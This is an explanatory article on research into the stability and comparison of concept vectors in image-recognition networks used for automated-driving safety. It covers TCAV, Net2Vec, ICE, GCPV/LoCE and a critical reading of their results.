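# Gesina Schwalbe and co-authors on the stability and comparison of concept representations in image-recognition networks

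## Why car makers need to inspect neural networks, and what a concept vector is

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes images by applying learned filters layer by layer. Driver-assistance and automated-driving systems use CNNs as object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find in a camera image and give the box a class such as "person" or "truck". Training sets the filters by adjusting millions of numbers until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of images. A person can't tell what the network has learned by reading those numbers, so researchers use a family of methods called concept analysis. These methods search the inside of the network for concepts, which are attributes of an image or image region that have a name in ordinary language ("head", "striped", "truck"). The result for each concept is a list of numbers called a concept vector.

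In 2023 Georgii Mikriukov, Gesina Schwalbe, Christian Hellert and Korinna Bade wrote three papers on how far engineers can rely on such vectors. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* measures whether recomputing a concept's vector gives the same result. *GCPV* computes a separate vector for every image, and *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* compares what different object detectors have learned.

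Schwalbe, Hellert and Mikriukov worked at the German automotive supplier Continental at the time. Mikriukov was also at Hochschule Anhalt, a university of applied sciences, as was Bade. The German economics ministry funded the stability study and GCPV through KI Wissen, a project on building existing knowledge into machine learning. Schwalbe completed a doctorate at the University of Bamberg in October 2022, while employed and funded by Continental, and moved to the University of Lübeck in January 2024. Since April 2026, Schwalbe has been junior professor for explainable artificial intelligence at Ulm University, according to the *About* page of Schwalbe's website.

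### The safety argument

*Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, Schwalbe's doctoral dissertation (2022), had already developed the reasoning behind the three papers, using an emergency-braking assistant as its example. In this assistant, a CNN receives single camera images of city traffic and returns boxes around pedestrians and cyclists. Other software estimates distances, tracks the boxes from image to image and monitors the network for errors, and a voting component then decides whether the car brakes. The CNN can cause a collision by missing a pedestrian or by detecting one who isn't there, in which case the car may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind.

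Before selling such a car, a manufacturer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Manufacturers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. For conventional software, engineers produce this evidence by deriving requirements from the hazards, writing code to meet them, reviewing one another's code, and testing it on typical inputs and at the limits of the permitted range.

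Schwalbe argues that these habits rest on assumptions that don't hold for neural networks. Engineers who test software assume that a function that behaves well on one input will behave well on similar inputs, but changes too small for a person to notice can flip a network's output. They also assume they know which factors influence the result, but a network may have learned a regularity in its training data that nobody thought of. Code reviewers assume they can read the program's rules, but a trained detector has no line of code that contains its rule for recognizing pedestrians. That information is spread across many filters, each of which helps encode several things at once.

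Accuracy figures don't show whether a detector relies on the right features. In one of Schwalbe's examples, pedestrians in cities often wait near street lights, so a detector may come to treat a street light as a sign of a pedestrian. It will then score well on test images from similar streets but miss people at a crossing that has no street light. Mikriukov and colleagues complain more generally in the comparison paper that researchers judge and compare CNNs mainly by performance metrics, which don't show how a network stores its knowledge.

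Engineers have knowledge they could check a detector against, but it is expressed in words. Schwalbe's standard example is "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". The network takes in pixels and outputs a handful of object classes, so "eye" is neither an input nor an output. Concept analysis looks for a representation of "eye" inside the network. If engineers can find one, they can test statements about eyes.

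One requirement in the dissertation is that a pedestrian detector should encode facial features. A parked car may hide all of a pedestrian except the face, so adding a face above the car turns a harmless scene into a dangerous one. To test whether a network meets this requirement, Schwalbe attached a small linear model to one layer and trained it on labelled images to mark the eyes. She then measured how well the marked regions matched the true ones on new images, using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover, which ranges from 0 to 1. She repeated this for each layer studied and took the best result as the network's score for the concept.

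One copy of SSD, a widely used object detector, was trained on computer-generated street scenes and scored 0.25 for "eye" and 0.28 for "leg". Another copy, trained on real photographs, scored 0.15 and 0.20. Schwalbe links the gap to detection accuracy, which differs by a factor of about 1.5. But according to the caption, the copy with the lower concept scores is the more accurate one, so either a label is wrong or the explanation fails. The requirement also sets no minimum score, so a safety engineer would still have to decide whether 0.25 is enough. Even a high score would only establish that the information is present in the layer, since a detector can encode eyes without using that information in its decisions.

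Engineers use the concept vector as a measuring instrument, so it must be stable. Suppose two engineers take the same network, the same definition of "eye" and the same images, but obtain different vectors. One vector may respond to eyes and the other to dotted patterns on clothing. The engineers then cannot tell whether a finding describes the network or only one run of the analysis, so neither vector should be used as evidence in a safety case.

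### What the standards and the law require

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. A company that follows it must identify hazards and rank them by how likely they are, how severe the harm would be, and how well the people involved could avert it. The company must then derive safety requirements from that ranking, document how it met them, and assemble the result into a safety case. The standard is much less strict about methods, which its tables grade as recommended or highly recommended depending on the hazard's rank. Manual inspection of software is one of these methods.

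Mikriukov and colleagues are inconsistent about whether transparency is required. In the abstract of the stability paper they call it "mandated" in automated driving, but in the introduction they write, more accurately, that ISO 26262 "recommends manual inspectability". That recommendation dates from a time when software meant code that a person had written. Schwalbe notes that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, explicitly advises against AI in safety-critical functions.

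The stability paper cites part 8, chapter 11, for the demands on verification tools. That chapter deals with confidence in software tools. A company must consider whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected, and how likely someone would be to notice the fault. If the risk is too high, the company has to qualify the tool, for instance by validating it. A concept-analysis program that engineers use to approve a pedestrian detector could leave an error undetected. The chapter does not require concept vectors to be stable. Schwalbe and her co-authors infer that requirement, and the inference is sound, because nobody can validate a tool whose output changes from run to run when the thing it measures has not changed.

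GCPV also cites a 2022 working draft of ISO/PAS 8800, on road vehicles and artificial intelligence. ISO published the finished text in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which requires less agreement among its members than a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262 for vehicle components that contain AI, the gap Schwalbe had described two years earlier. The three 2023 papers appeared before the finished text and so could not use it.

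Schwalbe and co-authors also cite the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, as a source of transparency duties. Most of the final law of 2024, including the transparency article for high-risk systems, does not apply directly to AI in cars, because Article 2(2) limits how the Act applies to products covered by the laws in section B of Annex I, which include vehicle type-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules under the type-approval regulations, and the Act sets no date for those rules. A car maker's reason to inspect a pedestrian detector therefore comes far more from the safety case than from the AI Act.

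### From a camera image to a concept vector

An example image, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, shows a woman stepping out from behind a parked car. Her head and torso are visible, but the car hides her legs.

The first layer of the CNN holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called an activation map or channel, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter produces one such map, and the next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack. Early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, while deeper ones respond mostly to complex shapes and parts of objects. The maps usually shrink from layer to layer. A deep layer might turn the street scene into 256 activation maps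 of 20 by 15 cells, and several of them would have high values in the cells around the woman's head.

Those 256 × 20 × 15 cells hold 76,800 numbers, which can serve as an image's coordinates in a space with 76,800 dimensions, the layer's feature space. Each image is then one point in that space. If the layer encodes "head", images with heads should lie in a different region from images without, and the direction towards the region with heads from the one without is a candidate for the concept vector.

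TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, finds this direction with a classifier. An engineer collects images that show heads and images that do not, runs them through the network up to the chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of points apart. The classifier computes a weighted sum of a point's coordinates and answers "head" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Its weights are the concept vector. Geometrically they stand at right angles to the boundary between the groups and point towards the side with heads. TCAV also yields a concept attribution, a score for how strongly, and in which direction, the concept influences one prediction. The engineer computes the gradient of the "person" score, which gives the change in the score for a tiny change in each of the 76,800 numbers, and takes its dot product with the concept vector:

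attribution = concept vector · gradient of the class score

A positive value for the street scene means that shifting the activations slightly towards "head" would raise the network's score for "person". The test for eyes left open whether the detector uses what it encodes. This value addresses that question, but only for small changes to this image's activations.

Net2Vec, which Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi published in the same year, also locates the concept in the image. Fong and Vedaldi assumed that a concept corresponds to a combination of filters, whereas earlier work had tried to match each filter with one concept. They gave each channel a single weight. For the street scene, the method multiplies each of the 256 activation maps by its weight, adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. Training adjusts the weights over many images until the bright area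 in the result covers the region a person has outlined as "head". Because each channel has one weight, the concept vector has only 256 entries. Schwalbe started from Net2Vec in the dissertation, and the linear model in the test for eyes is an extended version of it.

ICE finds concept vectors without using labels. It collects the activations of many images in one large table, with a row for every position and a column for every channel. It then uses non-negative matrix factorization to approximate this table as the product of two much smaller ones that contain no negative numbers. One of the small tables lists a few recurring patterns of channel activity, which serve as concept vectors. The other gives the strength of each pattern at each position, which provides a heatmap of each pattern for every image. In the street scene, one heatmap might highlight the woman's head and another the wheels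 of the car. ICE doesn't name the patterns, so a person has to look at the highlighted patches and decide whether they show heads, round things or nothing that has a name.

In supervised methods such as TCAV and Net2Vec, the engineer defines the concept in advance through examples. These methods suit requirements that someone has already written down, but the labels cost money, and the classifier returns a vector even for a concept that the network barely encodes. An unsupervised method such as ICE finds the dominant patterns in a layer, including ones that no engineer would have thought to look for. It could find, for example, the street light that stands in for a pedestrian. In GCPV, Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method together, because it is hard to quantify how a network's version of a concept differs from a human's. In the stability study, which combines the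 two, ICE finds image patches, a person names them, and TCAV computes vectors from the named patches.

### Why detectors are harder than classifiers

TCAV and ICE were designed for classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image. Mikriukov and colleagues had to adapt both methods before applying them to object detectors, partly because detectors work on large images and keep large activation maps. The original TCAV needs one weight for every cell of every map. A hundred or so labelled examples are too few to determine 76,800 weights, so many different vectors separate the examples equally well. Averaging each activation map to a single number cuts the vector to 256 entries, but discards all information about where in the image the concept appears.

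A detector also makes many predictions per image. The woman, the parked car and a cyclist further back each get a box with its own class scores, so the network has no single answer whose gradient could be computed. Schwalbe and her co-authors therefore start the calculation from the class score of one chosen box, and the attribution describes that detection alone. They also changed ICE to estimate how much a pattern matters to the prediction for each box, rather than for the image as a whole.

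The case a safety engineer most wants to understand, a pedestrian the detector missed, is also the most awkward to explain because the output contains no box for that person. The network produces raw boxes covering nearly the whole image, but a later processing step discards most of them because they have low scores or overlap with a higher-scoring box. Schwalbe and co-authors therefore go back to the raw boxes. The user marks where the pedestrian stands, the program selects the raw boxes with the highest IoU with the marked area, and the gradient calculation starts from their class scores. An engineer can then see whether the concept "head" raised or lowered the score for "person" in a detection that never reached the output. The explanation depends on how well the selected boxes match the pedestrian. If the best raw box lies mostly on a parked car, the attribution will describe the car.

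## Repeated-training tests: does the same concept give the same vector?

A concept attribution can't be more reliable than the vector it is computed from. With few examples, TCAV can return a different vector on each run. Been Kim and colleagues knew this in 2018 and recommended many runs followed by a significance test. In the stability study, Mikriukov and colleagues measured the variation and looked for choices that reduce it.

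### A score with two factors

They trained each concept's vector 15 times per layer, with different initial conditions each time, and combined two measurements:

retrieval stability = mean F1 score × mean cosine similarity

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most images that the classifier labels "head" show a head and the classifier finds most of the heads. The negative examples come from all the other concepts in the study, so a "head" vector has to separate heads from legs and torsos. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Fifteen runs give 105 pairs of vectors, and the second factor is the average cosine similarity over those pairs.

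Neither factor is enough alone. In the first tested layer of one detector, Faster R-CNN, one type of vector hardly changed between runs (cosine similarity 0.965) but was nearly useless, with a mean F1 score of only 0.528. Answering "head" for every image would score 0.5 if the test set held equal numbers of the three concepts. In the last tested layer of a classifier, EfficientNet, another type of vector reached an F1 score of 0.979, but its cosine similarity was 0.638, which puts the vectors from two runs about 50 degrees apart on average. Either vector would find the concept in new images, but the two could give quite different attributions.

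### How the test images were made

The study covers ten layers from each of three detectors (YOLOv5s, SSD and Faster R-CNN) and seven layers from each of three classifiers (ResNet50, SqueezeNet1.1 and EfficientNet-B0). For the classifiers, Mikriukov and colleagues took labelled images of "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots" from the public BRODEN collection. For the detectors, they made their own images of body parts.

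The researchers cut 2,679 boxes containing people, each covering at least 20,000 pixels, from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. ICE found ten recurring patterns in each of three YOLOv5 layers. The researchers inspected all 30 and kept three, which they named "legs", "head" and "torso". They saved 100 image patches for each concept. To make one sample, they rescaled one to five patches of a concept by up to 10 percent each and pasted them onto a 640-by-480-pixel background of random noise. Each run used 100 samples per concept, 80 for training and 20 for validation.

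With only 100 patches per concept and up to five in each image, some patches almost certainly appear in several images. The 80/20 split applies to the images, and the paper mentions no separate split of the patches. A classifier may therefore have been trained on some of the heads in the validation images, which would raise its F1 score.

### 1D, 2D and 3D vectors

A layer's output has three dimensions: channels, height and width. A 3D vector, the kind used in the original TCAV, has a weight for each of the 76,800 cells in the street-scene example. A 1D vector has 256 weights, one for each channel's average. A 2D vector has 300 weights, one for the average across channels at each position, so it shows where the layer is active but not which filters are responsible.

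The sixth tested layer of SSD shows how these choices affect the score:

| Vector | Mean cosine similarity | Mean F1 score | Retrieval stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.909 |
| 2D | 0.730 | 0.421 | 0.307 |
| 3D | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.517 |

The 3D vectors separate the concepts well, so their low score comes mainly from inconsistency across training runs. In the other networks, too, 1D vectors lead mainly because they are more consistent. In ResNet, 3D vectors have higher F1 scores than 1D vectors in every layer. The best 1D scores for the three detectors are close, at 0.915 for YOLOv5, 0.909 for SSD and 0.882 for Faster R-CNN. The gap between vector types is widest in shallow layers. In YOLOv5's first tested layer, 1D vectors score 0.732, 2D vectors 0.223 and 3D vectors 0.199.

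Mikriukov and colleagues recommend 1D vectors as the default, and their results support this. Their explanation for why 2D vectors failed is less certain. They take the failure as further evidence that networks encode concepts in combinations of filters, which may well be right. But if the patches lay at arbitrary positions in the test images, position carried no information about which body part an image showed, so a 2D vector had nothing to learn from. 2D vectors might do better on "sky" or "ground", which the researchers mention as suitable concepts but did not test.

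They also call the metric "agnostic" to the size of the vector. The formula works for any size, but it favours short vectors, which have fewer weights to determine and so tend to repeat better whether or not they are closer to the concept. The product can also hide the reason for a poor score. In Faster R-CNN, the 2D vectors of the tenth tested layer score 0.548 (0.832 × 0.659) and the 3D vectors of the ninth score 0.557 (0.638 × 0.873). The first result combines fair repeatability with weak separation, while the second combines weak repeatability with fair separation. An engineer should report both factors alongside the product.

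The choice of layer also matters. In YOLOv5, the best layer is the sixth for 1D vectors, the ninth for 2D and the eighth for 3D, so a company would have to run the test on its own network before choosing a layer.

### How many examples are enough

Mikriukov and colleagues repeated the test with 20, 40 and 60 training images per concept. Stability rose with the number of images, but 80 images were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. They therefore recommend at least 40 to 60 images per concept in the results section, but in the conclusion they set the minimum at 60, which is the safer figure.

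Later theory explains the flattening. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a concept vector, summed over its entries, falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of randomly drawn negative examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-text models gave the same rate. Wenkmann and Garreau held the concept examples fixed, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, also treat those as random and get the same rate. If this rate applies to the 2023 set-up, going from 20 images to 40 halves the variance, while going from 60 to 80 removes only a further twelfth of the variance at 20 images.

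The rate is general, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the starting level of the variance depends on the layer and on implementation details. They advise users to recalibrate the number of examples for each new network, so a fixed minimum of 60 would be a poor rule for a safety procedure.

### Attribution stability

The second half of the stability study concerns gradients, which can change sharply between two images that look the same to a person. An attribution may then switch from positive to negative. SmoothGrad, an existing technique, reduces this effect by adding random noise to copies of an image and averaging their gradients. Mikriukov and colleagues used 50 copies with 10 percent noise and computed every attribution with both the plain and the smoothed gradient.

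They compared the results in two ways. Sign agreement is the share of cases in which both attributions are positive or both are negative. Concept attribution deviation (CAD) measures how far the values move:

CAD = sum of |plain − smoothed| ÷ sum of |plain|

The sums run over all concepts and training runs. The test covered only ResNet and YOLOv5, chosen because their vectors were the most stable, so other networks may do worse. There were 1,500 attributions per layer for ResNet (500 zebra images with three concepts each) and 2,136 for YOLOv5 (712 boxes with three concepts each).

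Sign agreement was at least 0.90 in every layer of both networks. CAD varied far more. In ResNet, it fell from 31.3 percent in the first tested layer to 0.7 percent in the last with 3D vectors, and from 20.7 to 0.6 percent with 1D vectors. Gradients become less stable the further back from the output they are calculated, so the effect is greatest in the shallow layers.

Attribution values can change by almost a third while few signs flip, because a sign flips only if the value crosses zero. For example, if smoothing reduces nine attributions from 10 to 7 and changes a tenth from 1 to −1, the total change is 29 against an original total of 91. That gives a CAD of 32 percent, yet nine of the ten signs agree. The pattern is similar in ResNet's first layer, where 146 of 1,500 attributions flip sign.

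Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that gradient instability has minimal negative impact on concept analysis with TCAV. That is fair if an engineer only wants to know whether "head" counts for or against "person", but too generous if the engineer wants to rank concepts by influence or compare an attribution with a threshold, since both uses depend on the attribution values. They do recommend smoothing in the shallow layers of large networks, which takes more than 50 times as much computation.

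The perfect agreement in ResNet's last layer is also weaker evidence than it looks. Exactly 500 attributions in that layer were positive and 1,000 were negative, which would happen if one concept, presumably "stripes", had a positive attribution for every zebra and the other two had a negative one. If the signs were that uniform, there may have been few borderline cases for smoothing to change.

SmoothGrad is also an estimate, so the two attributions may both be wrong even when they agree. If they differ, the comparison can't show which is more accurate. Both use the same concept vector, so the test doesn't measure the variation seen across the 15 training runs.

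Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of a single attribution also falls as 1/N. But TCAV usually turns attributions into a score for a whole class, the share of its images with a positive attribution, and this score often stays unstable however many examples go into the vector. This happens because some images have attributions so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips their sign. One run might give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5, and TCAV users read 0.5 as a sign that the concept has no consistent influence.

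Researchers disagree about the remedy. Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting the available examples over several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues would train one vector on all the examples and score each image on a graded scale instead of as yes or no, so that an attribution near zero counts as about half. Under their statistical model, a suitable scale gives the same average as the repeated runs, with no larger variance. Averaging therefore makes sense if the original score is kept, but changing the score addresses the cause of the instability.

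### Repeatable vectors that miss the concept

Retraining on the same images can't reveal an error that those images cause. A classifier that learns to recognize "head" by skin colour may do so in all 15 runs, and if skin colour separates the validation images too, both factors of the stability score will be high.

Even without such a shortcut, a classifier's weights can point away from the concept. Training chooses the weights to separate two groups of images as cleanly as possible. If an unrelated signal makes the groups harder to separate, training adjusts the weights to cancel that signal, which turns them away from the concept's direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by adding concepts to images, such as timestamps to photographs of skin lesions. They took the difference between a layer's activations with and without the timestamp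 as the true direction. They then compared the classifier's weights with a simpler "pattern" vector, the mean activation of images with the concept minus the mean of images without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the pattern vector was closer to the true direction, while the classifier separated the images better.

This exposes a weakness in retrieval stability. The F1 score measures separation, and the vector that separates best may not be the one that points closest to the concept. Cosine similarity doesn't correct the error, because the vectors from every run can tilt the same way. The tilt also affects attributions. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on computer-generated birds in which a single body part defined each species, so the networks had to rely on that part. In two of three networks, TCAV scores showed this reliance fully when computed from pattern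 vectors, but only partly when computed from classifier weights. In the third network, both kinds of score showed it fully.

Pahde and colleagues still consider classifier weights better for detecting whether a concept is present. There is a strong case for using the pattern vector for attributions, since Wenkmann and Garreau also found it the most stable for a given amount of computing time. The 2023 study used only TCAV's classifier and left other kinds of vector to future work.

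Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) gave further reason not to rely on a good F1 score alone. In *Probing the Probes*, they trained classifiers without any example of the concept. For "horse", they first trained a normal classifier and collected images without horses that it mistook for horses. They then trained a second classifier with those mistakes as its positive examples. Over 148 concepts, the second classifiers recognized the real concept with an average accuracy of 74 percent, against 81 percent for the normal ones. The mean cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62. In SSD's sixth layer, 3D vectors for the same concept reached only 0.580 from one run to the next. The networks and vector sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but a similarity of around 0.6 clearly doesn't establish that two vectors represent the same thing.

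Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe three further ways in which a vector can mislead, using networks trained on simple coloured shapes:

- Vectors from different layers can give contradictory results. For one class, the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers were more than 93 percent accurate in every layer.
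- A vector can mix concepts that occur together. When every red shape in the training images was a triangle, "red" received a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour played no part in defining that class.
- A vector can encode a position along with the concept, such as "stripes on the left".

A 1D vector has no weights for position, which rules out the last problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that position-independent vectors matched their concepts better, which is a reason to prefer them besides repeatability. The other two problems remain. Choosing the layer with the highest stability score doesn't show that neighbouring layers would agree with it, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors in several layers. Heads and torsos appear together in most photographs of people, so a detector may mix them as the shape network mixed "red" and "triangle".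 Testing each concept against the others gives some protection, but only against mixing the three body parts in the study.

Three body parts and three textures are also a narrow basis for general advice. ICE had already found "legs", "head" and "torso" in YOLOv5, and a person had picked them for their clarity. A concept from a safety requirement, such as "eye", might be much harder to retrieve. The detectors had learned from photographs, not from patches on random noise, so high stability on the synthetic images doesn't guarantee high stability on street scenes. The study also didn't test what happens when two engineers collect different images of the same concept. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which this led to vectors with low cosine similarity.

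### What adversarial images change

All these tests use unaltered images. An adversarial image is one that an attacker has changed slightly to produce a wrong answer. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) examined how such changes affect the activations inside five image classifiers. The deeper the layer, the further the altered images lay from the originals in feature space. Under the strongest attacks, cosine similarity between original and altered activations fell to nearly 0.2 in the final layers of two networks. When the researchers applied ICE after an attack, some concepts had shifted to other parts of the image and others had been replaced by patterns with no recognizable meaning. Much of the change lay along a few directions, which depended mostly on the class the attacker wanted and hardly on the original class or the attack method. The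 researchers suggest that these directions could help to detect or remove attacks, but they did not build such a defence or test any object detectors. The finding about depth complicates concept analysis, because attacks distort activations most in the deep layers, where attributions were most stable in the 2023 study.

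## One vector per image: guided concept projection vectors and their successor

A vector that is the same in all 15 training runs can still be a poor summary of its concept. TCAV and Net2Vec produce one vector per concept, which assumes that the network encodes every instance in roughly the same way. But a detector might use one set of channels for a car that fills half the image and another for a car on the horizon, and a single vector trained on both might not represent either well.

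*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), a review that Schwalbe co-wrote, describes what a single vector misses. A concept may split into separate groups (sub-concepts), share its region of feature space with another concept (concept confusion), or include instances that lie far from all the others (outliers). A single direction also doesn't show how abruptly the network's representation changes, for example between intact and broken glasses. Lee and colleagues argue for describing concepts as regions or distributions. Their case is plausible, but the plot that illustrates it comes from their own per-image method, so it isn't independent evidence.

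Training many vectors on random subsets of the images would rarely isolate a sub-concept. If 10 of 100 car images show distant cars and an engineer draws 10 images at random, the chance that at least seven of those drawn show distant cars is about 8 in 10 million. Mikriukov and his co-authors therefore reduced the subset to a single image.

### How GCPV fits a vector

A guided concept projection vector (GCPV) has one weight per channel, like a Net2Vec vector, but the fit uses only one image and one labelled outline of the concept:

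1. Multiply each activation map by its weight and add up the results.
2. Rescale the sum so that it can be compared with the outline.
3. Apply the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns every value z into a number between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the mean absolute difference from the outline, which is 1 inside the concept and 0 outside. Add penalties on the size of the weights, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

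A layer with two channels of 2 × 2 cells is enough to show this. The first channel is active in both upper cells and the second in both right-hand cells, so their values are [1, 1; 0, 0] and [0, 1; 0, 1]. The concept fills the upper half of the image, so the target is [1, 1; 0, 0]. Without penalties, two choices of weights give these results:

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (4, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | [1, 2; 0, 1] | [4, 2; 0, −2] |
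| After the sigmoid | [0.73, 0.88; 0.50, 0.73] | [0.98, 0.88; 0.50, 0.12] |
| Mean absolute error | 0.405 | 0.189 |

The second choice is better because the negative weight suppresses the lower right cell, where only the second channel is active. The lower left cell stays at 0.50 for any weights because both channels are zero there.

GCPV uses two penalties on the weights. The L1 penalty grows with the sum of their absolute values (2 for the first choice, 6 for the second) and pushes unneeded weights to zero. The L2 penalty grows with the sum of their squares (2 for the first choice, 20 for the second) and discourages very large weights. The final vector balances matching the outline against keeping the weights small.

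After fitting a vector to every image, the researchers group the vectors by Ward linkage. This method starts with each vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. The researchers cut the resulting tree into a manageable number of clusters. The average of each cluster is the vector for a sub-concept, and the average of all the vectors for a concept can replace a Net2Vec vector.

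### The rewriting as LoCE

In the revised paper, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023, revised 2025), which the *International Journal of Computer Vision* has accepted, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade rename the vectors local concept embeddings (LoCEs). They dropped SSD, one of the two detectors in the 2023 version, and tested six networks. Three are CNNs (YOLOv5, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet), and three use transformers (the classifiers ViT and SWIN and the detector DETR). A transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a list, so the researchers put the patches back in their original positions to recover something like activation maps. They leave vectors that combine several layers to future work.

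They also replaced the loss, the quantity that the fit minimizes. For each pixel, let s be the value after the sigmoid and c the outline's value (1 or 0), and let α be the share of the image outside the outline. The printed formula is:

loss = mean over all pixels of [α · s · c + (1 − α) · (1 − s) · (1 − c)]

The program can't be minimizing this value, because it rises as the prediction gets closer to the outline. In the 2 × 2 example, it is 0.298 for the worse weights and 0.405 for the better ones. Minimizing it would produce a negative of the outline, but the published masks match their outlines well. The formula is probably missing a minus sign.

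Apart from a reversed sign and an added constant, the new loss is the old mean absolute error with pixels weighted by α and the L1 and L2 penalties removed. The weighting gives the concept and the background equal total influence, however small the object. This is an improvement for street scenes because, if a pedestrian covers 2 percent of an image, an empty mask has an unweighted error of only 0.02.

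GCPV had started each fit with all weights at one. Using the new loss, Mikriukov and colleagues compared four starting points on 950 images from MS COCO and chose to start from zero. Starting from zeros rather than ones raised the mean IoU from 0.16 to 0.62 in YOLOv5's layer 17 and from 0.21 to 0.65 in layer 20. The researchers nevertheless describe the differences in mean IoU as minimal and base their choice on the share of fits that ended with an IoU of exactly zero. In these two layers, none of the fits that started from ones failed in this way, while 4.5 and 2.1 percent of those that started from zeros did. But even a useless mask that covers the whole image avoids counting as a failure, because it overlaps every object. Starting from zero was the right choice, but the mean IoU supports it much better than the failure rate does.

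These numbers raise doubts about the 2023 vectors but are not conclusive. The old loss weighted pixels differently, and its penalties pulled the weights towards zero, which may have helped some fits recover from a bad starting point. Finding out how many GCPVs were poor fits would require testing both starting points with the original loss.

Fits that start from zeros can fail too, as 97 percent did in SWIN's first tested layer. SWIN's early layers process the image in separate windows, and the researchers suspect that no single set of weights can pick out an object spread over several windows.

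### Comparison with single-vector methods

In 2023 the team had reported better results than existing global methods. The 2025 version calls the vectors "competitive", and even that depends on which vectors are meant. This is the mean IoU in the last tested layer of each network, over 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals in MS COCO:

| Network | LoCE on its own image | Best-matching cluster average | Average of all LoCEs | Net2Vec |
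|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| DETR | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mikriukov and colleagues tested 17 layers. The average of all LoCEs did worse than Net2Vec in every layer, so an engineer who needs a single vector per concept should train it directly. The cluster averages did better than Net2Vec in 13 layers and worse in four, all in transformers. But the comparison favors having several vectors per concept, especially if the best match for each image is the vector with the highest IoU, because finding that vector requires the correct outline. The scores also cover all 3,212 outlines in the study, apparently including those used to compute the averages. They therefore support the objection to single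 vectors by showing that several vectors describe the known images better than one does, but they are weak evidence about new images.

In EfficientNet's last layer, the cluster averages scored higher than the individual LoCEs did on their own images, with 0.60 against 0.57 for people and 0.63 against 0.58 for animals. The researchers treat a LoCE's score on its own image as the highest that any average could reach, which these scores contradict. The fitting procedure had evidently missed better vectors for some images, either because it stopped at a poor solution or because minimizing its loss is slightly different from maximizing IoU.

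### Sub-concepts, confusion and outliers

In the 2023 study, clustering the vectors for "car" gave separate groups for near, middle-distance and far cars, and it did so again in YOLOv5 and DETR two years later. In the four classifiers, it gave groups only for near and middle-distance cars. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest this is because the classifiers had learned from pictures dominated by a single object and because their deep layers are too coarse for distant cars. A separate vector for distant cars would be useful for a braking assistant, because an engineer could check whether the detector encodes distant cars as well as it encodes near ones.

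It is less certain that the network itself has three categories of car. Distance varies continuously, and the researchers chose by hand where to cut the tree, so the three clusters could be divisions of a continuous range. Ward linkage also uses straight-line distance, which separates two vectors of different length even if they point the same way. Vectors for small and large objects might differ in length only because of how they were fitted. Clustering by cosine distance, which the researchers mention as an alternative, would help rule this out.

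They also describe the vectors with Gaussian mixtures, which model a cloud of points as several overlapping bell-shaped groups. They must first reduce the vectors from hundreds of dimensions to two. Many concepts need more than one group. The plots are easy to read, but the researchers acknowledge that the reduction distorts the data. The plots are therefore better for choosing which images to inspect than for counting sub-concepts.

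The evidence for concept confusion is stronger. Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors for all the MS COCO categories together, labelled each cluster with its most common category, and measured purity, the share of vectors that matched their cluster's label. Purity ranged from 0.22 to 0.61 depending on the network and layer, so even in the best case almost four in ten vectors sat in a cluster where another category was the most common. Part of the mixing comes from the procedure, which stops splitting small branches of the tree even if they are mixed. But "car", "bus" and "truck" were hard to separate in all six networks. The images in the mixed clusters revealed two causes. Some vehicles had been outlined twice, almost identically, once as "car" and once as "truck". The category "truck" also covered vans, pickups and articulated lorries, which look very different from one another.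 A manufacturer could correct the double labels and split the "truck" category.

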